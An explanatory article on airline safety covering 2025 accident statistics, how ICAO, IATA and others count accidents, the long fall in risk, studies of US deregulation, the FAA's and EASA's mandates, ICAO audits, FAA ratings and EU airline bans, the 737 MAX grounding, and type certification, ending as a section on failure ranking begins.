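# Aviation safety: regulation, certification and incident reporting

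## How airline flying became safe

Aviation safety is the practice of preventing aircraft accidents and reducing the harm they do. It includes the design and manufacture of aircraft, the training of crews, the control of traffic, the reporting of near misses and the investigation of crashes. The results are unusually good in airline flying. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the United Nations agency that sets minimum standards for national aviation authorities. It counted 85 accidents on about 38 million scheduled flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Four of the accidents were fatal, killing 387 people. Airlines carried nearly 5 billion passengers that year.

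Two-thirds of those deaths came from the crash of an Air India Boeing 787 after take-off from Ahmedabad on 12 June. It killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Mixed Results* (2026). Without that crash, the year's total would have been 127.

### Who does what

ICAO's standards take effect only when its 193 member states write them into national law and enforce them, usually through a national regulator. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also runs the country's air traffic control. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts safety rules for the EU.

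A manufacturer has to show its regulator that a new design meets the rules before airlines can carry passengers in it. Airlines maintain the aircraft, train the crews and run the flights under the regulator's supervision, while air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. After a crash, the country where it happened is responsible for the investigation. The US investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is independent of the FAA. It can recommend changes but not order them, so its recommendations become rules only if the FAA or Congress acts on them.

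### What counts as an accident

ICAO defines an accident as an event in which someone is killed or seriously injured, or the aircraft sustains serious damage or structural failure, between the time anyone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has left the aircraft. An injury is serious if it requires more than 48 hours in hospital, and most broken bones also count. A serious incident is an event in which an accident nearly occurred. According to the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the two differ only in the result. An incident is any other event that affected safety or could have done.

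Less serious events far outnumber accidents. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) found about 3 accidents and 87 reported incidents per million departures for a sample of large US airlines in the 1980s.

The published totals for 2025 also differ because organisations define accidents differently. IATA (2026), which represents over 370 airlines, counted 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights, 8 of them fatal. Its total is lower than ICAO's because it counts a non-fatal event only if the aircraft is a total loss or the damage exceeds $1 million or 10 percent of the aircraft's hull reserve value, whichever is lower. ICAO's damage test does not depend on cost, and ICAO also counts events in which the only harm is a serious injury, such as a flight attendant's broken leg. Such cases are common. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) lists 26 turbulence accidents,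 and two more in which cabin crew were seriously injured when their aircraft manoeuvred in response to a collision warning.

IATA's count of fatal accidents, however, is higher than ICAO's because it includes charter and cargo flights, such as the UPS freighter that crashed at Louisville in November. ICAO's announcement does not list its four fatal accidents, but they are very probably the Ahmedabad crash (260 deaths), the January collision near Washington (67), an Angara Airlines crash in July (48) and a LANHSA crash in Honduras (12), because these deaths add up to exactly ICAO's total of 387.

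| Source | Flights covered | Accidents, 2025 | Fatal accidents | Deaths, including people outside the aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | Scheduled flights, aeroplanes over 5,700 kg | 85 | 4 | 387 |
| IATA | Scheduled, charter and cargo flights, jets and turboprops of 5,700 kg or more | 51 | 8 | 429 |
| Flight Safety Foundation | Airliners certified for more than 14 passengers, including some with piston engines | 101 | 12 | 453 |

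ICAO's count of fatal accidents fell from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025, while IATA's rose from 7 to 8. Counts this small vary a good deal by chance. ICAO (2025) reported 66 accidents of all kinds in 2023 and 95 in 2024.

Differences in classification can also make accident statistics misleading. IATA announced that 2025 had no accidents from loss of control in flight, historically a leading cause of death. The Flight Safety Foundation counted six, five of them fatal. Much of the difference may come from IATA's "other end state" category, which it uses for, among other things, crashes it has too little information to classify. According to IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026), that category includes the Ahmedabad and Honduras crashes and accounts for 279 of the year's 394 deaths on board.

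### The fall since the first jets

Deaths per passenger-mile was once the usual measure of airline safety, but it can distort comparisons over long periods because most of the danger lies near the ground. *Airline Safety After Deregulation* (Oster, 2012) reports that cruising takes 57 percent of flight time and accounts for 6 percent of accidents, while take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing together take 6 percent of the time and account for 71 percent. A per-mile rate therefore improves whenever trips get longer, even if no flight becomes safer.

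Arnold Barnett of MIT instead uses death risk per boarding, which is passenger deaths divided by passenger boardings. This is the chance that someone who boards a randomly chosen flight will die on it. Fortune (2025) and MIT News together give his worldwide estimates, the latest of which he made with Jan Reig Torra.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death | Improvement on the period before |
|---|---|---|
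| 1968–77 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Over the four decades to 2008–17, the risk fell by a factor of about 23, slightly faster than halving every ten years. The last row covers only five years, and its midpoint is 7.5 years after the previous row's, so a 1.7-fold improvement is roughly the same rate of progress.

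The series starts after the first jets entered service, but American figures cover earlier years. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, found that about 110 airline passengers a year died in the early 1950s and about the same number in the mid-1990s, although passenger-miles had grown almost 35-fold. The death rate per passenger-mile fell by 3.7 percent a year in the 1950s and by 14.1 percent a year in the 1960s, when jets replaced propeller aircraft. Longer trips account for part of the decline, as the average journey grew from just over 500 miles in 1950 to almost 1,000 in the 1990s.

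It is less clear that the fall is continuing. IATA calculates fatality risk by adding up the share of people on board who died in each accident and dividing the total by the number of flights, so a crash that kills half the people on board counts as 0.5. The five-year average dropped from 0.21 per million flights in 2012–16 to 0.12 in 2015–19, and was still 0.12 in 2021–25. IATA's average rate for all accidents has also been flat lately, at 1.26 per million flights in 2017–21 and 1.27 in 2021–25. IATA points out that its $1 million damage threshold has not risen with inflation since 2005, so milder accidents now qualify. That may well hide some progress in the accident rate, but fatality risk does not depend on repair costs. Accidents are too rare for a few years of data to show whether progress has stalled.

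The world averages also combine regions with very different accident rates. In 2021–25, African airlines had 9.37 accidents per million flights, while airlines in IATA's North Asia region, which is mostly China, had 0.18.

### Why the risk fell

Many developments could explain why airline flying became safer. Jet and turboprop engines were more reliable than the large piston engines before them. Better navigation helped crews know their position, and ground-proximity warning systems alerted them when they were about to fly into terrain. Simulators let pilots practise handling failures too dangerous to stage in the air. Regulators tightened their rules, and investigators made recommendations based on what they learned from crashes.

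Savage credits the gains of the 1960s to jets and better air traffic control. Oster, looking back from 2012, names better equipment and better pilot training as the key improvements. Both are informed judgements, but neither rests on a measured effect for each cause. Most of these changes reached the whole industry within the same few years, so there was no group of airlines without them to use as a comparison. In her statistical work, Rose could not readily quantify technology, regulatory strictness, traffic control or congestion, so she made one adjustment per year for all of them together. This keeps them from distorting her other estimates but does not separate their effects.

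Savage found that accidents per departure on large US airlines stopped falling around 1980. For the next 16 years, the domestic fleet still relied mainly on Boeing 727s and DC-9s, and controllers worked with the same technology, which fits the idea that new equipment had driven the earlier gains. Yet the death rate kept falling for most of that time, partly because trips grew longer. Over the longer run, it also fell partly because crashes became easier to survive. The average accident killed 80 percent of passengers in the 1950s and less than 40 percent by the mid-1990s.

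US commuter airlines, the small carriers that serve short routes, provide the best chance to isolate the effect of regulation. In 1978 the FAA tightened their rules on maintenance, crew training, pilot qualifications and minimum equipment. Oster compares passenger deaths per million boardings in 1970–78 and 1979–85. Among the 20 largest commuter airlines, which already did most of what the new rules required, the rate barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. Among the next 30 it fell from 3.27 to 1.21, and among the rest from 13.32 to 4.08. One would expect this pattern if the rules worked, but it is not proof, because fleets were changing too. Savage gives most of the credit to turboprops, which grew from 23 percent of the commuter fleet in 1978 to 72 percent in 1994. When the rate for the top 20 fell to 0.12 in 1986–88, Oster attributed the improvement to better equipment. Both causes probably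 mattered, but the rules seem to have mattered more in 1979–85.

Ground-proximity warning targets one type of accident, controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the crew does not realise the danger. ICAO recorded one such accident in 2025. This narrow target should make the warning's effect easier to judge, but better charts, navigation and training also help prevent these accidents. The effect of learning from accidents is the hardest to separate, because an investigation prevents later crashes only through the other causes, by leading to a new device, a new rule or a change in training.

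### Did deregulation make flying more dangerous?

Until 1978 a US agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Congress then began to remove those controls. Critics feared this would make flying less safe, because price competition would lead airlines to skimp on maintenance and training, and inexperienced companies would enter the market.

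Economists first compared accident rates before and after deregulation in 1978. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying*, fitted a trend to the accident rates of large US airlines for 1955–77 and extended it forward. The rates after 1978 were close to the trend, and a regression of the logarithm of the accident rate on time showed no significant shift at deregulation, although rates in 1987–90 were slightly above trend. Savage repeated the regression with data to 1996 and reached the same conclusion. But when he fitted the trend only to 1960–78 and extended it forward, the accident rate after deregulation was well above the trend, while the death rate followed it until a run of bad crashes in the mid-1990s.

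The choice of starting year probably explains much of the difference. Accident rates hardly improved in the 1950s, so a trend that starts in 1960 is steeper and harder to sustain than one that starts earlier. Savage thought that safety technology had stopped improving, and he doubted that deregulation was to blame.

The causes of accidents are a sharper test, since an airline that cuts maintenance should have more equipment failures. Clinton Oster and Kurt Zorn, whose work Rose summarises, sorted accidents by the event that began each one. Between 1970–78 and 1979–85 the established airlines' accident rate fell by 54 percent, and accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71 percent. Kennet's study of 42 jet engines, also in Rose's review, found that engines went longer between shop visits after deregulation, with no change in their chance of shutting down. Airlines seem to have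 cut maintenance costs without making engines less reliable.

Comparisons of new and established airlines gave more mixed results, which depend heavily on the accidents counted. Kanafani and Keeler found no significant difference in total accidents between 25 entrants and the older carriers in 1982–85, and Evans, in a study of 105 airlines, found that the entrants' total accident rate was roughly half that of established airlines. The entrants look much worse on fatal accidents. Barnett and Higgins estimated a passenger's risk of death in 1979–86 at 1 in 11.8 million flights on established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on new ones.

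That fourteenfold gap is based on very few accidents. Of the 19 new airlines in the study, 16 had no passenger deaths and the other three had one fatal accident each. It is also unclear which airlines should count as new. World Airways, whose two accidents gave it a very high rate, had flown charters for years before it began scheduled service, and Kanafani and Keeler classed Southwest as new but Pacific Southwest as established, though both had previously flown within a single state. There is still some reason to take the worry seriously, because in Rose's own data airlines with more accumulated flying had fewer fatal accidents and incidents, other things equal.

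The fear about cost-cutting implies something more specific, that an airline short of money becomes less safe. Rose's 1990 paper tested this with 35 large US passenger airlines over 1957–86. She modelled the number of accidents as a Poisson process, the standard description of rare independent events:

expected accidents = departures × exp(a + b × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. Using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking losses caused by an accident for its cause. The other factors included average flight length, experience, the share of international flights and the year. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4 percent lower accident rate, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, at about 1.8 standard errors from zero. It grew larger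 and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which counts against the explanation that well-managed airlines are simply both more profitable and safer.

The link between profits and incidents was strongest among small airlines, where each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents. At the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reports. Incident data are weak evidence, because careful airlines may report more. But if struggling small airlines hid their incidents, the data would understate the link, so bad reporting is unlikely to have created it. Rose suggested that the FAA might use the pattern to decide where to send inspectors. She did not treat it as an argument against deregulation, which would also require showing how deregulation affected profits.

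Madsen later examined 133 US airlines over 1990–2007 and, as BYU News reported, found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than their target. Each 10 percent deviation from the target was associated with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. On this account, airlines close to their target are the riskiest, because a small saving on safety might determine whether they meet it. Rose's model allows the effect to run in only one direction, so it could not have detected this pattern. Money seems to affect safety, but the form of the relationship is unsettled.

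Deregulation also made tickets cheaper, which drew some travellers out of their cars, and driving is much more dangerous than flying. McKenzie and Warner estimated that this prevented about 1,700 road deaths a year. Rose thought that figure implausibly large, since it would mean that former drivers made up most of the growth in air travel. Savage's more modest estimate is 9 to 12 extra deaths a year in the air and 200 to 300 lives saved on the roads. Even if he overestimated the lives saved several times over, deregulation would still have prevented more deaths than it caused.

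None of these studies tests what happens when safety rules are removed, because the FAA kept its authority over maintenance, training and aircraft when Congress deregulated fares and routes. The FAA also made the rules for commuter airlines stricter in the year deregulation began.

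## Setting up regulators and judging those of other countries

The FAA's authority over safety, which Congress kept when it deregulated fares and routes, grew out of a mid-air collision. On 30 June 1956 a TWA Super Constellation and a United Airlines DC-7 collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying outside controlled airspace, where pilots had to see and avoid other aircraft. A controller had position reports showing both aircraft at 21,000 feet and expected in the same area at the same time, but his duties did not include warning them.

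Several bodies then shared responsibility for safety. The Civil Aeronautics Administration, part of the Commerce Department, ran the airways and enforced the rules. The Civil Aeronautics Board wrote the rules, investigated accidents, and controlled fares and routes. The armed forces managed much of their own traffic. After two more collisions between airliners and military jets in the spring of 1958, Congress passed the Federal Aviation Act. It created the Federal Aviation Agency to write the rules, enforce them and control shared airspace. The agency became the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967. Accident investigation stayed with the Board until that year, when it passed to the NTSB, so the regulator does not make the final judgment on its own part in a crash.

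### The duty to promote flying

The 1958 Act also gave the new agency two duties that could conflict. According to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*, the agency had to regulate air commerce to promote both its development and its safety, and it had to promote, encourage and develop civil aeronautics. Safety and growth often go together, because passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous. But they conflict when a safety measure is expensive and its benefit uncertain, or when an inspector must decide whether to stop a fast-growing airline from flying.

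On 11 May 1996 a ValuJet DC-9 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. Oxygen generators that a maintenance contractor had wrongly shipped as cargo had started a fire in the hold. That February, an FAA office had suggested that ValuJet should have to qualify again for its operating certificate. The NTSB's list of causes included the FAA's failure to require smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of cargo hold. Critics blamed the FAA's dual duty to promote aviation and regulate its safety, and the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, asked Congress to make safety the agency's primary mission.

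Congress did so in October, in the *Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the US Code with its editorial notes, Congress struck out "its development and", which left the FAA to regulate air commerce in the way that best promotes safety. It replaced "promoting, encouraging, and developing civil aeronautics" with "encouraging and developing civil aeronautics, including new aviation technology". It also added a first item to the list of what the FAA must consider, making safety and security the highest priorities in air commerce.

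The House and Senate negotiators who agreed the final text wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, only to address a public perception of conflict. Mary Schiavo, a former inspector general of the Department of Transportation and a critic of the FAA, emphasised this disclaimer in a PBS account reproduced in a Flyers Forum thread. In her view, Congress had changed little more than the terminology.

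The FAA's later conduct mostly supports her. In 2007 an FAA supervisor let Southwest Airlines keep flying 46 Boeing 737s that had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks. The following year, two FAA inspectors told Congress that the office responsible was too close to the airline. At the time, an FAA programme encouraged staff to treat airlines as customers. The agency later specified that its customers were the people who fly. One exception is a 1998 rule requiring airlines to fit smoke detectors and fire suppression in the type of hold that burned on the ValuJet flight, which the FAA had earlier rejected as too costly. But the crash killed 110 people and would probably have led to that rule under the old wording too.

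Accident figures vary too much from year to year to show whether the change in mandate made a difference. The FAA's own history records no passenger deaths on major scheduled US airlines in 1993, under the old mandate, but several serious accidents the next year. Most likely, the new wording gave the FAA a better legal defence for strict decisions but did not change the pressures on it. The FAA still depended on manufacturers for technical knowledge, and Congress continued to press it for faster approvals.

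### Europe's shared regulator

Europe at first had many national regulators and no common authority. From 1970 a group of them worked together in what became the Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), an association that drafted common codes for design, maintenance and flight operations. The codes had no direct legal force. Each country had to write them into national law, and could do so late or with its own additions, except where the European Community adopted a code itself, as it began to do with some in 1991. JAA teams examined new designs jointly, but each national authority then issued its own approval.

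A 2002 EU regulation created EASA, which opened in September 2003. EU regulations apply directly in every member state, so a design that EASA approves needs no further national approval. The JAA closed in 2009.

EASA certifies designs, drafts rules for the European Commission to adopt, and authorises airlines from outside the EU to fly there. National authorities issue certificates for individual aircraft, license pilots, and certify and inspect most airlines. EASA inspects the national authorities, and the Commission can take a state to court for not correcting failings. Since 2018 a state has been able to hand some of its oversight to EASA, as Hungary did for the airline Wizz Air.

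EASA therefore has less direct contact with airlines than the FAA has, and it does not run air traffic control. It still faces commercial pressure, since most of its income comes from fees that manufacturers and other applicants pay. However, these applicants cannot use another regulator instead, because only EASA can approve a large airliner's design for the EU. The EU's 2018 aviation regulation makes safety the principal objective and includes the competitiveness of European industry among its other objectives. On paper, this is close to the mandate the FAA has had since 1996.

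### International standards and the audits behind them

Neither regulator could protect its own travellers if foreign airlines followed weaker rules. The Chicago Convention, which 52 states signed in 1944, deals with this through minimum standards. ICAO's council adopts them by a two-thirds vote and publishes them in 19 Annexes, each on a subject such as pilot licensing, aircraft operations or accident investigation. A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference. The FAA therefore describes the standards as "presumptively binding", meaning that they bind a state unless it has given such notice.

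In return, the Convention obliges each state to recognise pilot licences and airworthiness certificates issued by other member states under rules at least as strict as the minimum standards. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft is fit to fly. Aircraft can therefore cross borders without a new inspection in every country, but this also means that a passenger's safety depends on a foreign inspector whose work the passenger's own government has usually never seen.

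ICAO began auditing that work in 1999. As ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains, auditors assess eight "critical elements" of a state's oversight in eight areas, such as airports, airworthiness and accident investigation. The audits of 2022–24 used a list of 790 questions. Auditors mark each question satisfactory, not satisfactory or not applicable, and the score is a simple percentage:

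effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with 600 applicable questions and 420 satisfactory answers would score 70 percent. Every question has the same weight, so a missing manual can lower the score as much as a missing inspection. To correct for this, ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions with the greatest effect on safety.

The average score of the 159 states that ICAO had assessed under its current method rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024, but the gain was uneven.

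| Critical element | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| 2. Operating regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| 3. An authority with staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| 4. Qualified technical personnel | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
| 5. Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| 6. Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
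| 7. Surveillance | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| 8. Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores rose by an average of 9.6 points on the first five elements, which concern setting up a regulator, but by only 3.7 on the last three, which concern its daily work of licensing, inspecting and getting problems fixed. States have found it easier to pass laws and train staff than to make airlines correct faults. ICAO put the world average at 69 percent for 2025 and again named the resolution of safety problems among the greatest weaknesses. Its auditors identified 2,862 deficiencies that year and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026).

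Some scores are also very old. ICAO's April 2026 list for Asia and the Pacific (ICAO, 2026) gives South Korea 98.25 percent for airport oversight, based on an audit in May 2008. In December 2024, a Jeju Air 737 overran the runway at Muan, South Korea, and hit a concrete-reinforced mound that supported a landing antenna, killing 179 people. An audit from 16 years earlier could hardly have warned of the crash, but anyone who looked up the score would have thought the country's airport oversight was nearly perfect. ICAO scheduled a new audit of South Korea for 2–15 December 2026.

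States can postpone their ICAO audits. Seven did so in 2025, including Canada and the Philippines, and Bangladesh has moved its 2026 audit to 2027. ICAO strongly urges states not to ask for delays. It is also considering a limit on how long audit results stay valid, but has not decided.

### Three responses to weak oversight

The strongest action ICAO can take is to declare a significant safety concern. It cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. ICAO declares a concern when a state lets the holder of an approval keep using it without meeting minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO publishes the concern and informs all member states, which decide whether to impose restrictions. A concern can cover a single activity, such as air navigation services in Zimbabwe's case. ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization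 Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026) reported in August 2026 that the country had resolved it.

The FAA restricts airlines from countries that fail its assessment of safety oversight. It assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or have codeshare agreements with US airlines, under which one airline sells seats on another's flights. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* uses the same eight critical elements as ICAO but gives only a pass or a fail. Under the FAA's *IASA Results Definitions*, Category 1 countries meet ICAO standards and Category 2 countries do not. Airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue at their current level under closer FAA surveillance, but cannot expand or change their services. Airlines that do not yet fly there cannot start. Both groups may still offer new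 flights if they wet-lease the aircraft, hiring them together with their crews, from an airline under acceptable oversight.

The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), the latest published list, puts Bangladesh, Russia, Venezuela and a group of six Eastern Caribbean states in Category 2. These four entries compare with nine in 2021, after Mexico's downgrade, according to OPSGROUP. Three of the nine, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, have since moved up to Category 1. Another three, Curaçao, Ghana and Pakistan, no longer appear in either category, probably because of a rule that the FAA announced in *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013). The rule removes countries whose airlines have had no US flights or codeshares for four years and whose regulators have had no significant dealings with the FAA, so a country's absence from the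 list does not mean that it has passed.

The European Union goes furthest, banning some airlines from flying to, from or over its territory. Its list dates from 2006. Two years earlier, a Flash Airlines 737 had crashed off Egypt, killing 148 people, most of them French tourists, and it emerged that Switzerland had already barred the airline. The EU created the common list to stop any one country from keeping such knowledge to itself. National experts advise the European Commission on each update.

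Euronews' *EU Air Safety List update* (2026) reported that the list had 154 banned airlines after its latest update, in June 2026. According to FlyMag, 126 of them are banned because of inadequate oversight in 16 states, another 22 hold Russian certificates, and only six are listed for their own deficiencies. One of the six is Air Express Algeria, which the EU added in June after its experts found shortcomings. Two further airlines may fly to the EU only under restrictions.

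### Thailand's ten years

ICAO, the FAA and the EU responded differently to Thailand's safety problems in 2015. Thailand reportedly satisfied only 21 of 100 criteria when ICAO auditors visited in January, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. The government did not correct the worst problems in time, and ICAO declared a significant safety concern in June. The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 in December, which prevented Thai Airways from resuming US service after it had ended its last US route in October. The EU also examined Thai airlines in December but banned none.

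Thailand then split in two a department that had both regulated aviation and run airports. It also required airlines with international flights to reapply for their certificates. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

Part of that gap arose because ICAO was concerned with an immediate danger, while the FAA requires a country to meet minimum standards in every element of oversight. The delay also shows how long a rating can restrict airlines after the most urgent problem has gone. Other countries have recovered much faster. India fell to Category 2 in January 2014 and regained Category 1 in 2015, according to EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026). The Hindi newspaper Jagran (2026) reported that the FAA audited India again in November 2026.

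### Do ratings and bans make flying safer?

ICAO's evidence that its audits work is weak. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate of 1975–99 to later traffic. Accidents fell well below the projection, and ICAO partly credits its audits, along with better technology and other measures. But the risk of dying on a flight had been falling for decades before the first audit, so a projection that holds the rate constant would make almost anything introduced in 1999 look effective.

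Comparing countries is more informative. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* cites an ICAO finding from around 2010 that audit scores correlate with accident rates. The regional figures fit this. In 2024 the states of western and central Africa averaged 36 percent for resolving safety problems, against 70 percent in the European and North Atlantic region, and African airlines have a much higher accident rate. But wealth could explain much of the pattern, since richer states can afford better inspectors and their airlines can afford newer aircraft, better airports and more training.

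There is better evidence that the threat of losing access changes what governments do. Thailand reorganised its regulator while under restrictions. Kyrgyzstan, whose airlines the EU had banned since 2006, suspended the certificates of five of them as part of its effort to end the ban, according to ch-aviation (2026). That left seven airlines, and the EU lifted the ban in June 2026. Governments also prepare before they have anything to lose, and *Kazakhstan Completes Key Aviation Safety Review Ahead of Potential US Flights* (Kemelova, 2026) describes one case. But the pressure does not work everywhere. Bangladesh, Venezuela and the Eastern Caribbean states were in Category 2 in 2021 and still there in 2025. A poor country with few flights to the United States gains less from an upgrade and may struggle to pay for one.

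Passengers also add some pressure. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) summarises a survey in which only 8 percent of Europeans said they would still book with an airline on the list. But only 12 percent check the list before flying, so the ban itself surely matters more than the warning to passengers.

The main objection to national ratings is that well-run airlines suffer for their government's failings. ICAO and the FAA both accept that they are judging the state. ICAO's *USOAP Results* notes that a significant safety concern does not necessarily indicate a deficiency in any airline. A restricted airline can keep selling tickets by wet leasing, and the European Commission allows the leased aircraft to carry a banned airline's colours. The airline still has to pay for someone else's aircraft and crews while its own cannot fly the route.

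Defenders of national ratings reply that an airline needs a good regulator to stay safe. A visiting inspector can establish that an airline is safe this week, but only the national authority is there to notice if it later starts skipping maintenance. This is a fair argument for caution, but it does not require treating every airline in a country alike. The EU banned all Indonesian airlines in 2007, then lifted the ban on Garuda and three others in 2009 and on the rest in 2018. Such exceptions are fairer to the airlines but require more inspection work from the EU. The FAA makes no such exceptions, although its freeze is milder than a ban for airlines that already fly to the United States.

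### Accepting another regulator's approval

A new airliner needs a type certificate, which is a regulator's approval of the design. The Convention does not require countries to recognise each other's type certificates. A country that registers an imported aircraft issues the airworthiness certificate itself, so it first has to accept the design. Countries with strong regulators use bilateral agreements to avoid repeating the whole examination, which would take years.

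The agreement between the United States and the EU took effect in 2011. When Boeing wants European approval for a design, the FAA, as the regulator of the country of manufacture, carries out the main examination and forwards Boeing's application to EASA. The two regulators sort the project by novelty and risk. The FAA's approval is enough for some minor changes, while EASA issues its own approval for others without a technical review. A new type or a major change gets a technical review that concentrates on new technology, differences between American and European rules, and subjects that have caused trouble before. EASA relies on the FAA's findings for everything else. The same procedure applies in reverse when Airbus wants American approval.

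This process, called validation, avoids a great deal of duplicated work, but the second regulator may miss whatever the first one misses. In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, and EASA validated it later that month. Neither had recognised the danger in MCAS, the software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. When a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying, and other regulators followed its lead.

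### March 2019

That deference lasted until the second crash.

| Date in 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 March | An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashes near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people |
| 11 March | China and Indonesia ground their airlines' MAX aircraft; the FAA tells other regulators that the type is still airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, the UK and EASA stop MAX flights; the FAA says it has found no basis for a grounding |
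| 13 March | Canada grounds the MAX, and the FAA does so hours later |

China's regulator pointed out that two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed within five months of each other, both soon after take-off. The FAA wanted data that linked the accidents. It acted once satellite tracking showed that the two flight paths were similar and evidence from the crash site also suggested a link.

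An unnecessary grounding would have done much less harm than a third crash. It would have cost airlines money for some days or weeks, while a crash could have killed another 150 people or more. The FAA's position had some merit, because a regulator that grounds a type on suspicion will sometimes be wrong, and the foreign authorities knew less about the design than the FAA did. But the FAA also had more reason for suspicion than anyone else, since it had estimated after the first crash that more accidents were likely if Boeing did not correct the aircraft.

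The break lasted well beyond that week. EASA set four conditions for letting the MAX fly again. It would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without leaving any of the work to the FAA, and it would review the aircraft's critical systems more broadly. Investigators had to understand both accidents well enough, and crews had to receive adequate training. EASA's own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020.

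The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, and Canada and EASA followed in January 2021. Canada and EASA let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA's procedures did not include. EASA also temporarily barred the MAX from certain high-precision approaches. It got Boeing to commit to developing a further source of data on the angle at which the wing meets the air, because a faulty reading of that angle had set off MCAS in both accidents. China did not approve the design changes until December 2021, and its airlines did not resume MAX passenger flights until January 2023.

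EASA has since examined more American designs itself. Patrick Ky, then its director, said in 2021 that it would increase its independent review of US projects, and the agency looked closely at the flight controls of Boeing's 777X, a large airliner then awaiting approval. Such reviews can catch errors that the FAA misses, but they also lengthen certification and require engineers who understand the design almost as well as its manufacturer. Few countries have such engineers, so most will keep relying on the FAA or EASA.

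## Approving a new aircraft design

The steps for examining a new airliner are much the same whether the FAA or EASA leads. The regulator decides which rules the design must meet and agrees with the manufacturer on how to prove that it does. The manufacturer then spends years producing the proof. Engineers can test many things directly, such as the strength of a wing, but it is much harder to show that a failure nobody has seen will almost never happen.

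### From application to certificate

The manufacturer briefs the regulator on the aircraft and files an application. *Type Certificates*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, normally requires the design to meet the rules in force on the filing date. This gives engineers a fixed set of rules, but it could also tempt a manufacturer to apply early to avoid stricter ones. A time limit makes that harder. According to EASA's *Aircraft certification*, the manufacturer of a large aircraft has five years to complete certification under the agreed rules, although EASA can extend the period.

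The regulator then sets the certification basis, which is the list of requirements for that design. For US airliners, most of these requirements come from Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes several ways to adjust the list. The FAA can add a special condition when a design has a novel feature that the rules do not cover. It can make an equivalent safety finding, which accepts a design that does not meet a rule exactly as written but is just as safe. It can also grant an exemption.

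Special conditions can last for decades. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, electrical signals replace the mechanical link between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces on the wings and tail, so pilots may not feel that a surface has almost reached its limit. Since the early 1980s, special conditions have required manufacturers to provide some indication of this. The FAA did not add the requirement to its general rules until *System Safety Assessments* (2024). Special conditions let the FAA approve the new technology without waiting for a general rule, but it had to issue them for one design after another.

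Next, the manufacturer writes certification plans that state how it will show compliance with each requirement. It may use calculation, simulation, laboratory tests, flight tests or inspection, and sometimes the service record of similar equipment. For example, it runs ground tests to show that the structure can survive a bird strike. The regulator reviews the plans before the main work begins, so that the two sides can agree on what an expensive test would prove before the manufacturer runs it.

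Before official tests, FAA inspectors check that the prototype matches the drawings, so that the results apply to the design under review. The FAA then authorises the flight tests that count towards approval. The manufacturer must show that the design complies with the rules, and the regulator must find that the evidence is good enough. The FAA (2022) treats producing the data, using them to argue for compliance and making the finding as separate activities. Neither EASA nor the FAA checks everything itself. EASA examines the riskier subjects in more detail, and the FAA lets manufacturers' own staff make many findings on its behalf, as the next section explains.

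When the findings are complete, the manufacturer certifies that the design meets the agreed requirements and the FAA issues the type certificate. The factory needs a separate approval.

### Ranking failures by their effects

Section 25.1309 of Part 25 covers equipment failures and applies to nearly every system on an airliner. The worse the effect of a failure, the less likely the rule requires it to be.

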